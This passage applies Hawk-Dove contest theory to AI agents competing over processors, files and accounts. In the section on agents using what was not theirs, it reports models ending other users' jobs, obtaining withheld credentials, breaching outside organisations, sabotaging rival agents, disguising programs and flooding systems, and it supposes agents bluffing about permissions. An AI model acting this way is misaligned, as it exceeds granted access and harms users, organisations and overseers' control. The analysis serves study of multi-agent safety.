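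Owners can also punish intruders. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) studies cases where an intruder can steal part of an owner's resource, such as some of the food in a territory. If intruders cannot tell owners apart, defence evolves only if it saves an owner more than the owner loses by defending. If owners differ in aggressiveness and intruders can learn which ones fight, intruders come to avoid the aggressive owners. Defence can then benefit an owner even when it does not reduce the amount stolen in a given theft. For example, suppose each theft takes 2 from the owner, and defending loses the owner another 1 without recovering anything. An owner that never defends and suffers theft 90% of the time loses 1.8 on average. One that always defends, and so suffers theft only 30% of the time, loses 0.9.

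Defence deters an intruder only if it hurts enough to make another source of food more attractive. A reputation for fighting is not enough by itself. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* finds that reputation can deter intruders, but assumes that a fight leaves both sides worse off. With V = 6 and C = 2, an intruder gains by fighting even if it is certain that the owner will resist.

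An operator or platform can penalize fights, and the kind of penalty determines whether the agents still need a convention. If it penalizes both sides by more than 2 for each fight, an intruder no longer gains by fighting an owner that resists. Owner-respect and its reverse are then both stable, so the agents still need a convention to settle which side yields. The platform has to detect fights but doesn't have to know who held the resource. If it penalizes only intruders, it does have to know who the owner was. Owner-respect then becomes the only stable outcome, but because of an imposed rule rather than a convention. Either penalty must be larger if some fights go undetected. If the platform detects one fight in ten, the penalty has to be more than 20.

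## What if one agent is the stronger?

In most of the examples so far, each side had an even chance of winning a fight. Let p now be the intruder's chance. An intruder that attacks an owner who will fight gains V with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, which comes to

pV − (1 − p)C

on average. An intruder that yields gets 0, so it does better by attacking if

p > C/(V + C)

With V = 2 and C = 6, the threshold is 6/8 = 0.75. An intruder that would win 60% of fights can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2 from attacking, so it should leave the owner alone even though it is stronger. An intruder that would win 80% can expect 0.4 and should attack. When the sides are evenly matched, the condition for attacking reduces to V > C, as in the previous section.

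The threshold is higher if winners get hurt too. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, subtract a separate cost from the winner's prize. If that cost were 0.5 in the example, the intruder would need an 80% chance of winning. They also suggest estimating a contestant's chance of winning by dividing its strength by the combined strength of both. With that formula and no cost to winning, an intruder gains by attacking only if it is more than C/V times as strong as the owner, or three times in the example.

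Below the threshold, possession can still settle the contest, but less securely against a stronger intruder. An intruder of equal strength should yield if more than a third of owners fight, but one that wins 70% of fights should yield only if more than 71% of owners fight.

Learners may also fail to reach owner-respect. Suppose intruders are always somewhat stronger, perhaps because newcomers run on newer models. If learners start out equally aggressive in both roles, this advantage tips them towards the reverse convention, just as a prize worth more to intruders does. Owner-respect would still be stable once established.

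### When strength and possession point to different winners

Most animal contests are unequal, and in 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker worked out what follows from that. Biologists call fighting strength resource-holding power, or resource-holding potential. It includes anything that helps an animal win, such as size, weapons or a better position. Hammerstein's *The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (1979), a working paper that preceded his 1981 article of the same title, considered contests with more than one asymmetry, such as differences in both strength and ownership.

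In the Hawk-Dove game, the threshold shows which of the two can decide the contest. An intruder yields to an owner who will fight if p is below C/(V + C). By the same reasoning, an owner yields to an intruder who will fight if the owner's own chance, 1 − p, is below C/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 6, this gives three ranges:

| Intruder's chance of winning | Who can take the prize under a stable rule |
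|---|---|
| Below 25% | Only the owner |
| 25% to 75% | Either side, depending on the convention |
| Above 75% | Only the intruder |

A rule based on possession alone is therefore stable if no intruder has more than a 75% chance of winning a fight. A rule that always gives the resource to the stronger side is also stable, and so is a rule that combines the two, such as letting the owner keep the resource unless the intruder would win more than 70% of fights. Any cut-off between 25% and 75% would work, and the agents could settle on one as arbitrarily as on any other convention.

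The middle range widens as fights become more harmful. With C = 18, it runs from 10% to 90%. As C falls towards V, the range shrinks to a single point at 50%, and only strength matters. If V exceeds C, fairly well-matched contestants both fight, but badly matched ones can still avoid a fight because the weaker does better by yielding. With V = 6 and C = 2, this happens when the weaker contestant's chance of winning is below 25%.

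Male dung flies may follow a combined rule, respecting possession unless they are clearly stronger. Males guard females that are laying eggs, and other males sometimes try to take them. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker, in *Dung fly struggles*, found that the attacker was almost always larger than the male in possession. But the same pattern would appear if males ignored possession and simply avoided larger opponents. Observing males only slightly larger than the owner would help distinguish the two explanations, because these males should hold back only under the combined rule.

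### When neither side is sure who is stronger

These calculations assume that both contestants know p. According to the encyclopedia entry *Resource Holding Potential* (2017), many animals' displays and opening moves in a fight help them assess an opponent with less risk of injury.

Such estimates can be fairly poor and still prevent most fights. In a model by Maynard Smith and Parker, half of the animals are large and half small, and a large one always beats a small one. Each animal judges whether its opponent is smaller, equal or larger, and is wrong one time in three, though it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one or the reverse. With C three times V, as in the worked example, fighting only opponents that seem smaller is a stable strategy. A fight then happens only if two equals each take the other to be smaller. Each makes this mistake one time in six, and half of all pairs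 are equal, so only one contest in 72 ends in a fight.

An agent that relies on appearances can also be fooled. When two funnel-web spiders contest a web, they vibrate it, which shows who is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. Maynard Smith and Parker show that if others cannot detect a bluff, an animal gains by looking stronger than it is while still acting on its true strength. An AI agent could do the same by claiming permissions it does not have. The ability to detect bluffs does not always spread, because an animal that sees through one may enter a fight that others would have avoided. In their model, if deceptive appearances hide real equality as often as they hide a real difference, the ability spreads only when C is less than twice V.

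Contestants may also learn about their strength during the fight. Maynard Smith and Parker describe a contest of up to five rounds for a prize worth 10, in which losing successive rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from the payoff. If the stronger side wins every round, an animal should give up as soon as it loses the first. If the stronger side wins only 75% of rounds, one loss is weaker evidence, and the stable strategy is to continue until losing the third round. If the sides are equally strong, the result is a mixture in which 28% give up after losing the first round and 72% are prepared to continue to the fourth. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) likewise finds that selection favours short contests when fighting greatly reduces the payoff, each round is informative and the difference in strength is large.

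### When the same two agents meet again

Two agents that meet repeatedly can use the result of one fight to avoid the next. Hall and colleagues ran tournaments between many strategies for the Hawk-Dove game, in which pairs played 1,000 rounds and neither side owned the prize beforehand. When both sides knew their chances of winning, only one strategy was stable by itself at all three fighting costs tested. It usually fights if it is stronger and yields if it is weaker. But if both sides would gain from fighting, and its own gain would be less than half the prize, it plays tit for tat, starting with Dove and then copying its opponent's last action.

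The outcome depends on how evenly matched the pair is. In these tournaments, the winner of a fight always lost a tenth of the prize's value. The percentages in the last three columns are the weaker side's chance of winning.

| Cost of losing, as a share of the prize | Weaker side always yields | Both keep fighting | They share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 18% | 18% to 36% | 36% to 50% |
| 60% | Below 40% | Never | 40% to 50% |
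| 120% | Always | Never | Never |

When both agents keep fighting, the stronger one gets more from fighting than from sharing, and the weaker one still gets more from fighting than from giving way. Once fighting is harmful enough, every pair forms a dominance relationship, in which one agent regularly plays Hawk and the other plays Dove.

Hall and colleagues also tested animals that had to estimate their strength from the results of their fights. The successful ones generally fought at first and then settled into a stable relationship. The animals took longer to judge their strength when the two were closely matched. Some of the most cautious learners did poorly, because an unlucky early defeat could make a strong animal give up.

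The same problem can protect owners from stronger intruders. Suppose an intruder starts with no idea of its strength and estimates its chance of winning as (wins + 1)/(fights + 2). Its first estimate is 50%, which is below the 75% threshold, so it never attacks an owner that would fight and never discovers that it would win, say, nine fights out of ten. If it started as if it had already won four fights, its estimate would be 83% and it would attack, but one defeat would lower the estimate to 71% and make it stop. Owner-respect can therefore last among unequal agents because nobody tests it, although learners that explore at random eventually will.

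An agent that plans ahead may decide that a test is worth the risk. Suppose it is always the intruder, and one fight would reveal which side always wins. If its chances of winning are even, its average payoff from that fight is −2. But half the time it would learn that it can take a prize worth 2 in every later contest. That is an average gain of 1 per contest, so the test is worthwhile if the agent expects more than two later contests.

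Retaliation can discourage an agent from fighting to learn its strength. In the tournaments, a population could do very well with a strategy called Grim, which plays Dove until the opponent plays Hawk and then plays Hawk forever. A newcomer that tested its strength against Grim had to fight in every later round in which it played Hawk. Even a strong newcomer usually ended up worse off than if it had shared from the start.

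Past results are useful only while strength stays the same. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an older red deer stag, which may beat a younger one early in the breeding season but not after weeks of guarding females with little time to eat. An AI agent's strength could change overnight if its operator installed a new model or gave it more computing power, and its rivals would then have to test it again.

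### A pecking order among equals

Dominance does not require a difference in strength. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six identical learners in an environment called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the six split into three random pairs, each of which played one round of a game like Hawk-Dove. A Hawk got 5 against a Dove, which got −2. Two Doves got 0 each, and two Hawks got −10 each. Each agent observed only which opponent it faced. There was no resource to hold, so no agent was an owner or an intruder.

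Each agent had its own neural network and learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The researchers measured how often each agent played Hawk against each opponent. They counted one agent in a pair as dominant if its rate was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's.

All 300 groups developed a hierarchy, but most developed one that no other group had. There were 248 different hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times each. Only 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The rest ranked the agents in a line from top to bottom. There are 720 ways to rank six agents in a line, and 300 random draws from them would produce about 245 different orders. Rachum and colleagues therefore found about as many hierarchies as one would expect if chance alone decided each agent's rank.

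The hierarchies were linear more often than chance would produce. If each of the 15 pairs had settled its relationship by a separate coin toss, only about 2% of groups would have formed a linear hierarchy. Linear hierarchies may have been more common because an agent uses the same network against every opponent, so learning to fight one makes it more likely to fight the others.

The hierarchies depended on agents recognising each other. When the researchers replaced the opponent's identity with a random one in more of the episodes, the difference in aggressiveness within pairs shrank. They also moved some trained agents into a group of untrained ones. With two trained and four untrained agents, a median of 80% of the relationships among the untrained agents matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. A subordinate that played Hawk against a trained dominant agent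 usually got −10, so the untrained agents quickly learned their ranks.

Rachum and colleagues used only one learning algorithm. In preliminary experiments with faster learning, agents seemed to settle into one rank for a while and then move to another.

### Who beat whom and who holds what

Rank in Chicken Coop is as arbitrary as possession in the basic model. But rank belongs to an agent, while ownership passes to whoever holds the resource, so the role-swapping test described earlier would distinguish a rule based on rank from one based on possession.

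Respect for ownership and a fixed ranking also divide the gains differently. With V = 2 and C = 6, agents that respect ownership and take equal turns as owner average 1 each. Under a fixed ranking, the dominant agent in a pair gets 2 every time and the other gets 0. A fixed ranking can be divisive in Grafen's sense, but it held in Chicken Coop because even the lowest agent lost more by fighting than by yielding.

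Agents need to know much more about each other to follow a ranking than to follow a possession rule. A group of six has 15 pairs, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. Strangers can't tell which of them ranks higher unless they can see some sign of rank or have heard about each other's earlier fights. A possession rule works at a first meeting as long as both sides can see who the holder is. This makes it suited to large, changing populations, while rankings suit small groups whose members meet often and remember the results.

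### What makes an AI agent strong

An AI agent may win a contest because it is faster, has more computing power, is more skilled or has wider access rights. Access rights can matter most, because an agent with administrator permission to shut down another's program may win every time, in which case its p is 1. The threshold C/(V + C) is always below 1, so even a very large loss from a failed attack will not deter an agent that cannot fail. Deterring it would take something else, such as a penalty for attacking.

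Even a modest difference in speed or skill can be decisive, because software can repeat a contest many times in a few seconds. Suppose an intruder has a 60% chance of winning each attempt to seize a resource, and the side that wins most of 11 attempts keeps it. The intruder then wins the whole contest 75.3% of the time. This is just above the threshold in the example, so attacking is worthwhile if the two sides incur the loss C only once, at the end.

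An agent may also be strong in one contest and weak in another. Extra computing power may help it guess a password but not edit a file it has no permission to change. If agents rank each other by strength, they may need a different ranking for each kind of resource.

### When holding a resource makes the holder stronger

Possession can make an agent stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker mention contests between insects, discussed by Parker in 1974, in which position gives one side an advantage. An AI agent that holds a processor can use it to defend itself, and one that controls an account can change the password.

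If two agents are otherwise equal but holding the resource doubles the holder's strength, the intruder wins one fight in three under the formula that Hall and colleagues suggest. This is within the 25% to 75% range, so either convention would still be stable, although learners that start equally aggressive in both roles would settle on owner-respect. If holding the resource more than tripled the holder's strength, the intruder's chance would fall below 25%. Owner-respect would then be the only stable outcome, and intruders would yield because they were likely to lose, whatever the convention.

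Swapping the roles would not reveal this difference, because the holder would win either way. An experimenter would also have to make the two agents fight and count how often the intruder wins. In the worked example, an intruder win rate below 25% would be enough to explain why intruders yield. If the rate were between 25% and 75%, they could be yielding because of a convention.

Possession can also be a sign that the holder was already strong. Suppose the stronger agent always wins, and an owner has gained and kept its resource by beating randomly chosen rivals. A newcomer of unknown strength can beat this owner only if it is stronger than the owner and all those rivals. Its chance of winning is one in three if the owner has beaten one rival, and one in five if the owner has beaten three. The newcomer should therefore yield even if holding the resource gives the owner no advantage.

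Possession becomes a less reliable sign of strength once newcomers start to rely on it. If they all yield, weak owners keep their resources as easily as strong ones, and later owners may only have been the first to arrive. Yielding, which began as a sensible response to stronger owners, would then continue as a convention until enough newcomers challenged owners again.

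## Can agents tell who possesses a digital resource?

A newcomer can yield to the owner only if it knows there is one. A butterfly holding a hilltop is easy to see, but a processor, folder or account may carry no sign of who holds it, or several signs that point to different agents. If each agent reads the signs in its own favour, both play Hawk and the convention fails.

### Six signs of possession

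| Sign | What it shows | Who can see it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | A program is using the machine now | Agents allowed to list that machine's programs | A frozen program still appears, while a job waiting to restart does not |
| File lock | A program has claimed a file | Programs on the same system that check for locks | A crash can leave some kinds of lock behind |
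| Lease | An agent may use the resource until a set time | Agents that can query the service granting the lease | A delayed holder may carry on after the lease expires |
| Reservation | An agent may use the resource during a booked period | Agents with access to the booking system | The job ends early or never starts, but the booking remains |
| Credential, such as a password or key | Its bearer can get in | The bearer and the service that checks it | It may work long after the job is over, or stop working without notice |
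| Name in a log | Which account used the resource at a recorded time | Agents allowed to read the log | It is out of date as soon as the user leaves |

Of these, a running process is closest to possession in the biologists' sense, because it shows actual control. Reservations and credentials show permission, which an agent can have without using the resource, and a log shows only past use.

The best sign of possession depends on the resource. For a processor, a natural sign is a running program. Stored files stay in place without one, so a folder that nobody has opened for a month may still matter to its owner. Network capacity is gone as soon as an agent has used it, so an agent can hold little except a reserved share. Several agents can log in to one account at once without noticing each other, and each may take its working password as proof that the account is its own.

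A name may not show which agent possesses a resource. A log usually records an account, and many agents may run under the same one. Agents may also choose the same names for their work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes 30 agents that started building a game together. Eighteen of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository.

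A lease is meant to prevent stale claims, but shortening it to clear them sooner makes it more likely to expire while the holder is still working. Suppose a holder renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds. If it crashes, the lease still has between 40 and 60 seconds to run, so other agents wait about 50 seconds for a resource nobody is using. A 6-second lease renewed every 2 seconds would cut the wait to about 5 seconds. But a holder delayed for 10 seconds by a slow network would lose its lease mid-task, and might carry on without knowing that another agent had taken over.

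### An idle processor with two holders

Suppose agent A has booked a processor from 2:00 to 4:00. At 2:10 the processor is idle, so agent B starts an hour-long job on it. A arrives at 2:20, delayed by a slow download. A has the reservation and B has the running process, so each has reason to think it is the owner.

B may have had good reason to start. Suppose agents abandon 20% of bookings, and 5% of the remaining bookings are still idle after ten minutes. Out of 100 bookings, 20 are idle at that point because the agent is not coming and 4 because it is late. An agent that takes an idle processor therefore has a five in six chance that the agent that booked it will never arrive. B can no longer rely on those odds once A arrives, because A's arrival shows that this booking was one of the four.

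When A has booked a resource and B is running a process on it, whether they fight depends on which sign of possession each goes by. If a share s of agents go by bookings and the rest by running processes, A plays Hawk with probability s and B with probability 1 − s. They fight in s(1 − s) of these disputes, which is one in four if agents are evenly divided. With that even split, V = 2 and C = 6, each agent's average payoff is 0.25, compared with 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium.

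This confusion need not last if both agents can see both signs. They can treat "booked but absent" and "running but unbooked" as the two roles, and by the earlier learning equations, they should settle on a rule that favours one or the other. But if B can't see the booking system, an idle processor looks the same to it whether booked or free, so B can't learn to treat the two cases differently.

Time may also change whose claim is stronger. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds from their territories for short periods and released them after other pairs had moved in. The contests between the original pairs and their replacements lasted longer than those between residents and ordinary intruders, and were more likely to involve physical fights. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. Escalation first increased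 with the length of their stay and then declined. This would make sense if both pairs had a serious claim for a while and the original pair's claim gradually faded, though the replacements may instead have come to value the territory more. B also has more to lose the further its job has progressed.

### How many mistakes a convention can survive

Suppose that everyone follows owner-respect, but each contestant independently mistakes its role with probability e. The true owner then plays Hawk with probability 1 − e and the true intruder with probability e, so they fight in e(1 − e) of contests. The two agents together receive V from a peaceful contest and V − C from a fight. Each therefore averages

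V/2 − (C/2) × e(1 − e)

which is 1 − 3e(1 − e) in the worked example.

At the mixed equilibrium, one contest in nine ends in a fight and each agent averages 2/3. Owner-respect pays less than this once e(1 − e) exceeds 1/9. Solving e² − e + 1/9 = 0 gives

e = (1 − √(5/9))/2 ≈ 0.127

or about 0.13. The limit is this low because owner-respect involves more aggression than the mixed equilibrium. Half of all actions are Hawk, whatever the error rate, compared with a third at the mixed equilibrium. Owner-respect does better only as long as it keeps Hawks from meeting each other.

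To find out whether the convention would last, consider an agent that reads its role as owner. With probability 1 − e it is right, and its opponent plays Hawk with probability e. With probability e it is wrong, and its opponent is the true owner, who plays Hawk with probability 1 − e. Altogether it meets a Hawk with probability 2e(1 − e). It should fight as long as this is below V/C, which is 1/3, so e(1 − e) must be below 1/6. The limit is

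e = (1 − √(1/3))/2 ≈ 0.211

or about 0.21. An agent that reads its role as intruder meets a Hawk at least half the time, so it should always yield. This is the 79% accuracy that learners needed earlier to reach a pure convention from an unreliable sign of their role.

| Chance of mistaking one's role | Contests that end in a fight | Average payoff | Is owner-respect an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
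| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 10% | 9% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 12.7% | 11.1% | 0.67 | Yes |
| 17% | 14.1% | 0.58 | Yes |
| 21.1% | 16.7% | 0.50 | Only just |
| 25% | 18.8% | 0.44 | No |

At error rates between 13% and 21%, agents would all do better at the mixed equilibrium, but no agent gains by being the only one to abandon the convention. At an error rate of 17%, for example, an agent that follows the convention averages 0.58, while one that always played Dove would average 0.5, because half of its opponents play Hawk.

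When fights are more harmful, a lower error rate is enough to undermine owner-respect. With C = 18, owner-respect has a lower payoff than the mixed equilibrium once e passes about 1.3%, and it stops being an equilibrium at about 6%. So the agents with the most to gain from avoiding fights also need the clearest signs of possession.

The calculation assumes that the two contestants make mistakes independently. If both consult the same register, an error in it does not start a fight. Both treat the agent it lists as the owner, that agent takes the prize, and the average payoff is still 1. A shared register that is wrong 20% of the time can therefore prevent fights better than two private records that are each wrong 10% of the time.

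### When only the newcomer is mistaken

A newcomer that finds a resource unattended may believe that it owns the resource, while the real owner has no doubts. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues modelled this kind of mistake and mention an owner's temporary absence as a natural cause. The idle processor is a similar case.

In their repeated game, animals search for sites over many periods. An injured animal can no longer search, and it gives up its site if another attacks. An animal gets the most if it ends the game uninjured and with a site, less if it has a site but is injured, and nothing if it has no site. Without mistakes about ownership, owner-respect could evolve in this game only if owners were more likely to win fights. It could evolve more easily when intruders sometimes believed they were owners. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues also found that such mistakes could allow owner-respect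 under a wider range of conditions in a single contest, but concluded that the mistakes do not fully explain why the reverse convention is so rare.

The effect of one-sided mistakes depends on the game. In the simple Hawk-Dove game used here, they can weaken either convention, and the cost of fighting determines which one they weaken more. If an intruder mistakes itself for the owner with probability m, the same reasoning as before shows that owner-respect is stable when m is below V/(2C − V), and the reverse convention is stable when m is below (C − V)/(C + V).

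| | Owner-respect is stable if m is below | Reverse convention is stable if m is below |
|---|---|---|
| V = 2, C = 6 | 20% | 50% |
| V = 2, C = 2.5 | 67% | 11% |

Under owner-respect, a mistaken intruder attacks an owner that will fight back, so mistakes do more damage when fights are more harmful. Under the reverse convention, a mistaken intruder yields to an owner that also yields. An agent that believes it is the owner can then gain by playing Hawk, because its opponent may yield. If fights do little harm, even a small chance of this makes Hawk worthwhile. The two limits are equal when C is twice V.

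### Learning what a sign means

The agents discussed so far know what each sign means, though they sometimes misread it. Agents may first have to learn the meaning. *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game* (De Beule, 2012) gives the example of a label reading "private property", whose meaning no animal could inherit through its genes. De Beule simulated agents that receive a signal before each contest. One agent is told that it is first and the other that it is second, but neither signal initially means "fight" or "yield".

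The agents learn by a form of the Roth-Erev rule used in the simulations of hosts and visitors. They keep separate scores for Hawk and Dove under each signal. After each contest, a factor λ sets how much of the old scores for that contest's signal remains. The prize was worth 2 and the penalty for a fight was 3, and De Beule added 0.5 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers.

The starting scores determine how quickly agents learn. Suppose λ is 0.99 and an agent plays Hawk against a Dove in its first contest and gets a payoff of 2.5. If its scores started at 1, Hawk's score is now 3.49 and Dove's is 0.99, so it has a 78% chance of playing Hawk the next time it sees the same signal. If they started at 100, the chance is only 50.6%. Agents that learn fast risk settling on the wrong action, while slow ones may take very long to settle.

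Even with favourable settings, a fixed group of agents did not always form a shared convention, because different agents could settle into different habits. Under those settings, replacing some agents at random with new ones solved this problem. The newcomers tended to learn whatever habit was becoming common, which made it more common still. Populations could settle on either respecting owners or the reverse.

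De Beule then let learners compete with agents that always played Hawk or always played Dove, in populations of 100 where success determined which agents were replaced. Learners had an advantage under a wide range of settings if they played enough contests between replacements. If they learned too quickly, they lost this advantage but did no worse than the others.

By this account, almost any consistent mark on a digital resource could come to signal possession. But an AI agent that begins each job with no record of earlier ones has little time to learn such a signal, and if all the agents in a population were like this, there would be no experienced ones to learn from. De Beule's signals were also unusually clear because every contest had exactly one first player and one second player, whereas in the dispute over the idle processor, both agents could believe they were first.

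### When agents used what was not theirs

Developers have reported several cases in which AI agents disrupted or gained access to resources that belonged to others. In one, a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), to end a particular evaluation job. The model ended all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions also obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, which gave them access but no right to use it.

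In the second case, Claude models breached three organisations outside the company during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

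A model might break into a real system because it mistakes the system for part of an exercise, or because it does not care whose system it is. To investigate this, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm was now more likely. Misreading the situation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

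These two cases are only indirect evidence about rival agents, because the boundaries the models crossed were human ones. Each breach involved a single Claude instance, so no other agent could have fought back. A model that ignores a company's access rules might still yield to a rival that defends its files, and one trained to respect people's property might treat another agent's work as an obstacle.

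An experiment in Anthropic's report on multiagent systems provides more direct evidence. Three agents running the same model each had to convert the same program on a shared server into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. In runs lasting up to four hours, agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own. Some disguised their programs as another agent's, and a name attached to a program is a poor sign of possession if a rival can copy it.

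Each agent had valid instructions to change the same program, so each had reason to see itself as the rightful holder and the others as intruders. There were 120 runs per model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force. In several runs, the agents held a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers let the winner keep control.

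The experiment shows that agents may fight over a resource when none of them clearly holds it. It does not test whether agents respect possession, because no agent began with an established claim that the others could see. A test could let one agent finish its version first, mark that version as the agent's work, and vary which agent gets the head start.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a game in a shared code repository. When the agents were Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview, a typical agent wrote almost all the code in its own files, and the agents avoided most conflicts by hardly working together. A repository records who wrote each line, so these agents could have recognised and respected each other's files. They may equally have stayed in their own files because they had enough to do there, like the agents in Territory: Rooms that never left their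 rooms.

### What locks and access controls settle

An enforced lock removes the option to fight, so it works whatever the newcomer believes about its own role. But many locks are advisory, meaning they stop only the programs that check for them. An advisory lock is a sign of possession, and agents that respect it without being told to may be following a convention.

Designers can also keep agents apart. The training system in *Let It Flow* (2025) runs its agents' environments in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* requires cybersecurity evaluations to run by default in a sandbox without internet access, with the keys to the model's own service kept outside. Keeping the keys out of reach prevents an agent from misusing them, whether or not it would have respected the owner's claim.

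A lock protects whoever has it, but agents may still compete to get it. In one experiment in Anthropic's multiagent report, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. They flooded it with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. A failed request does almost no harm to the agent that sends it, so the agent has little reason to hold back, even though the flood makes the system worse for everyone.

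Designers also have to decide when a holder should lose its lock, because a lock can enforce different rules equally well. In the example of the idle processor, agents abandon one two-hour booking in five. If each booking locks the processor for its full length, this wastes an average of 24 minutes per booking. Releasing the lock after ten idle minutes would reduce the waste to 2 minutes, but agents would lose 4 in every 100 bookings by arriving late.

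Expired leases cause a related problem, because a delayed agent may send commands after its lease has expired and another agent has taken over. A system can number its leases in order and reject any command that carries an old number. The delayed agent then cannot damage the new holder's work by mistake, although it may still lose its own work.

Locks and permissions also depend on who can change them. In the conflict over the shared server, some agents won by revoking the others' access. Permissions could not settle that dispute because the agents were allowed to change them. If two agents both have administrator rights, they may really be competing for control of the access system.

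Agents trained only where locks are enforced may learn that trying to take a locked resource is useless, but they have no chance to learn when it is wise to yield to a holder. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they will leave other agents' resources alone if an operator later removes the locks or gives them wider permissions.

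## What changes when the contestants are copies?

Two AI agents that compete for a resource may be copies of one program. A company that runs a thousand agents may give them all the same model and similar instructions, so each often meets opponents that behave the same way. In the basic model of contests, opponents instead come at random from a mixed population.

The usual measure of this difference is assortment, written r. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) expresses it as the chance that an agent using strategy A meets another agent using A, minus the chance that an agent not using A meets one. Suppose 10% of agents run a new version of a program. Those agents meet the new version in 55% of their contests, and agents running the old version meet it in 5%. Then r is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, as if each agent met its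 own type in half of its contests and a random agent in the other half.

### How assortment protects owners

Consider a rare Hawk in a population that respects owners. With probability r it meets another Hawk and gets (V − C)/2. Otherwise it meets an owner-respecter and gets V as owner or (V − C)/2 as intruder, which averages (3V − C)/4. The owner-respecters nearly always meet each other and average V/2. The Hawk therefore fails if

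r(V − C)/2 + (1 − r)(3V − C)/4 < V/2

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives V(1 − r) < C(1 + r), or

V/C < (1 + r)/(1 − r)

| Assortment r | Owner-respect survives if V/C is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 1 | No limit |

At r = 0 the limit is 1, so respect for owners collapses when the prize is worth more than a fight costs, as described earlier. At r = 0.5 it survives prizes worth up to three times the cost of fighting. The example with V = 6 and C = 2 is exactly at that limit. A Hawk meets another Hawk half the time and gets 2, and meets an owner-respecter the other half and averages 4. Its overall average is 3, the same as an owner-respecter's. At r = 0.6 the Hawk's average drops to 2.8 and it dies out.

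Assortment can also let owner-respecters spread in a population of Hawks, who always fight. With V = 6 and C = 2, a rare owner-respecter gets an average payoff of 3 when it meets its own type and 1 when it meets a Hawk. At r = 0.6 its overall average is 2.2, against 2 for the Hawks, so owner-respecters spread. The condition is the same as before, V/C < (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Doves gain less from assortment than owner-respecters do, because Doves always let a Hawk take the whole prize, while owner-respecters resist it half the time. A rare Hawk spreads among Doves whenever V/C exceeds r/(1 − r), which is only 1 at r = 0.5. The reverse convention gains exactly as much as owner-respect, so assortment makes it easier for a possession convention to survive but does not favour owner-respect over its reverse.

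### Two exact copies and one resource

When r is 1, every strategy meets only itself. Dove, owner-respect and the reverse convention all average V/2, and only Hawk does worse, at (V − C)/2. If two Doves can share the prize without loss, copies gain nothing by acting based on who holds it.

But many digital resources are hard to share. Two programs can divide disk space, but they may not be able to edit the same file at once. Suppose that when both play Dove, both step back and the resource goes unused. With V = 2 and C = 6, copies that cannot tell their roles apart do best by each playing Hawk a quarter of the time. Both then step back in nine contests out of 16 and fight in one, and each copy averages 0.25. Copies that can see who holds the resource average 1 by following either convention.

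Even the 0.25 requires the copies to randomise separately. Without randomness, copies that receive the same input always both play Hawk or both play Dove. To choose differently, they need some difference between them, such as separate random numbers, different serial numbers or, as with the role input described earlier, the fact that one already holds the resource. In that last case, the rule "keep it if you have it, otherwise leave it" makes identical programs do opposite things.

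Exact copies are rare in practice. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents must have the same underlying model, quantization (the numerical precision at which the model's weights are stored), surrounding software and prompt to be exact copies. Most agents that people call copies are therefore only similar, and r or something like it lies between 0 and 1.

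### Contests between relatives

Biologists faced the same problem with relatives, which share some of their genes and so are more likely than strangers to behave alike. In the simplest cases, r is the degree of relationship, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Biologists disagreed about how to count payoffs when relatives fight, and Bergstrom (2000) recounts the dispute in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*.

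Maynard Smith proposed counting what biologists call inclusive fitness. An animal's payoff is then its own plus r times its relative's:

own payoff + r × relative's payoff

In 1979 Alan Grafen objected, in *The Hawk-Dove Game Played between Relatives*, that this can give the wrong answer. An animal with relatives around it meets its own strategy more often than it would by chance, and its payoff should reflect whom it actually meets. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted the argument and gave Grafen's measure the name personal fitness:

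r × (payoff against its own strategy) + (1 − r) × (payoff against the usual strategy)

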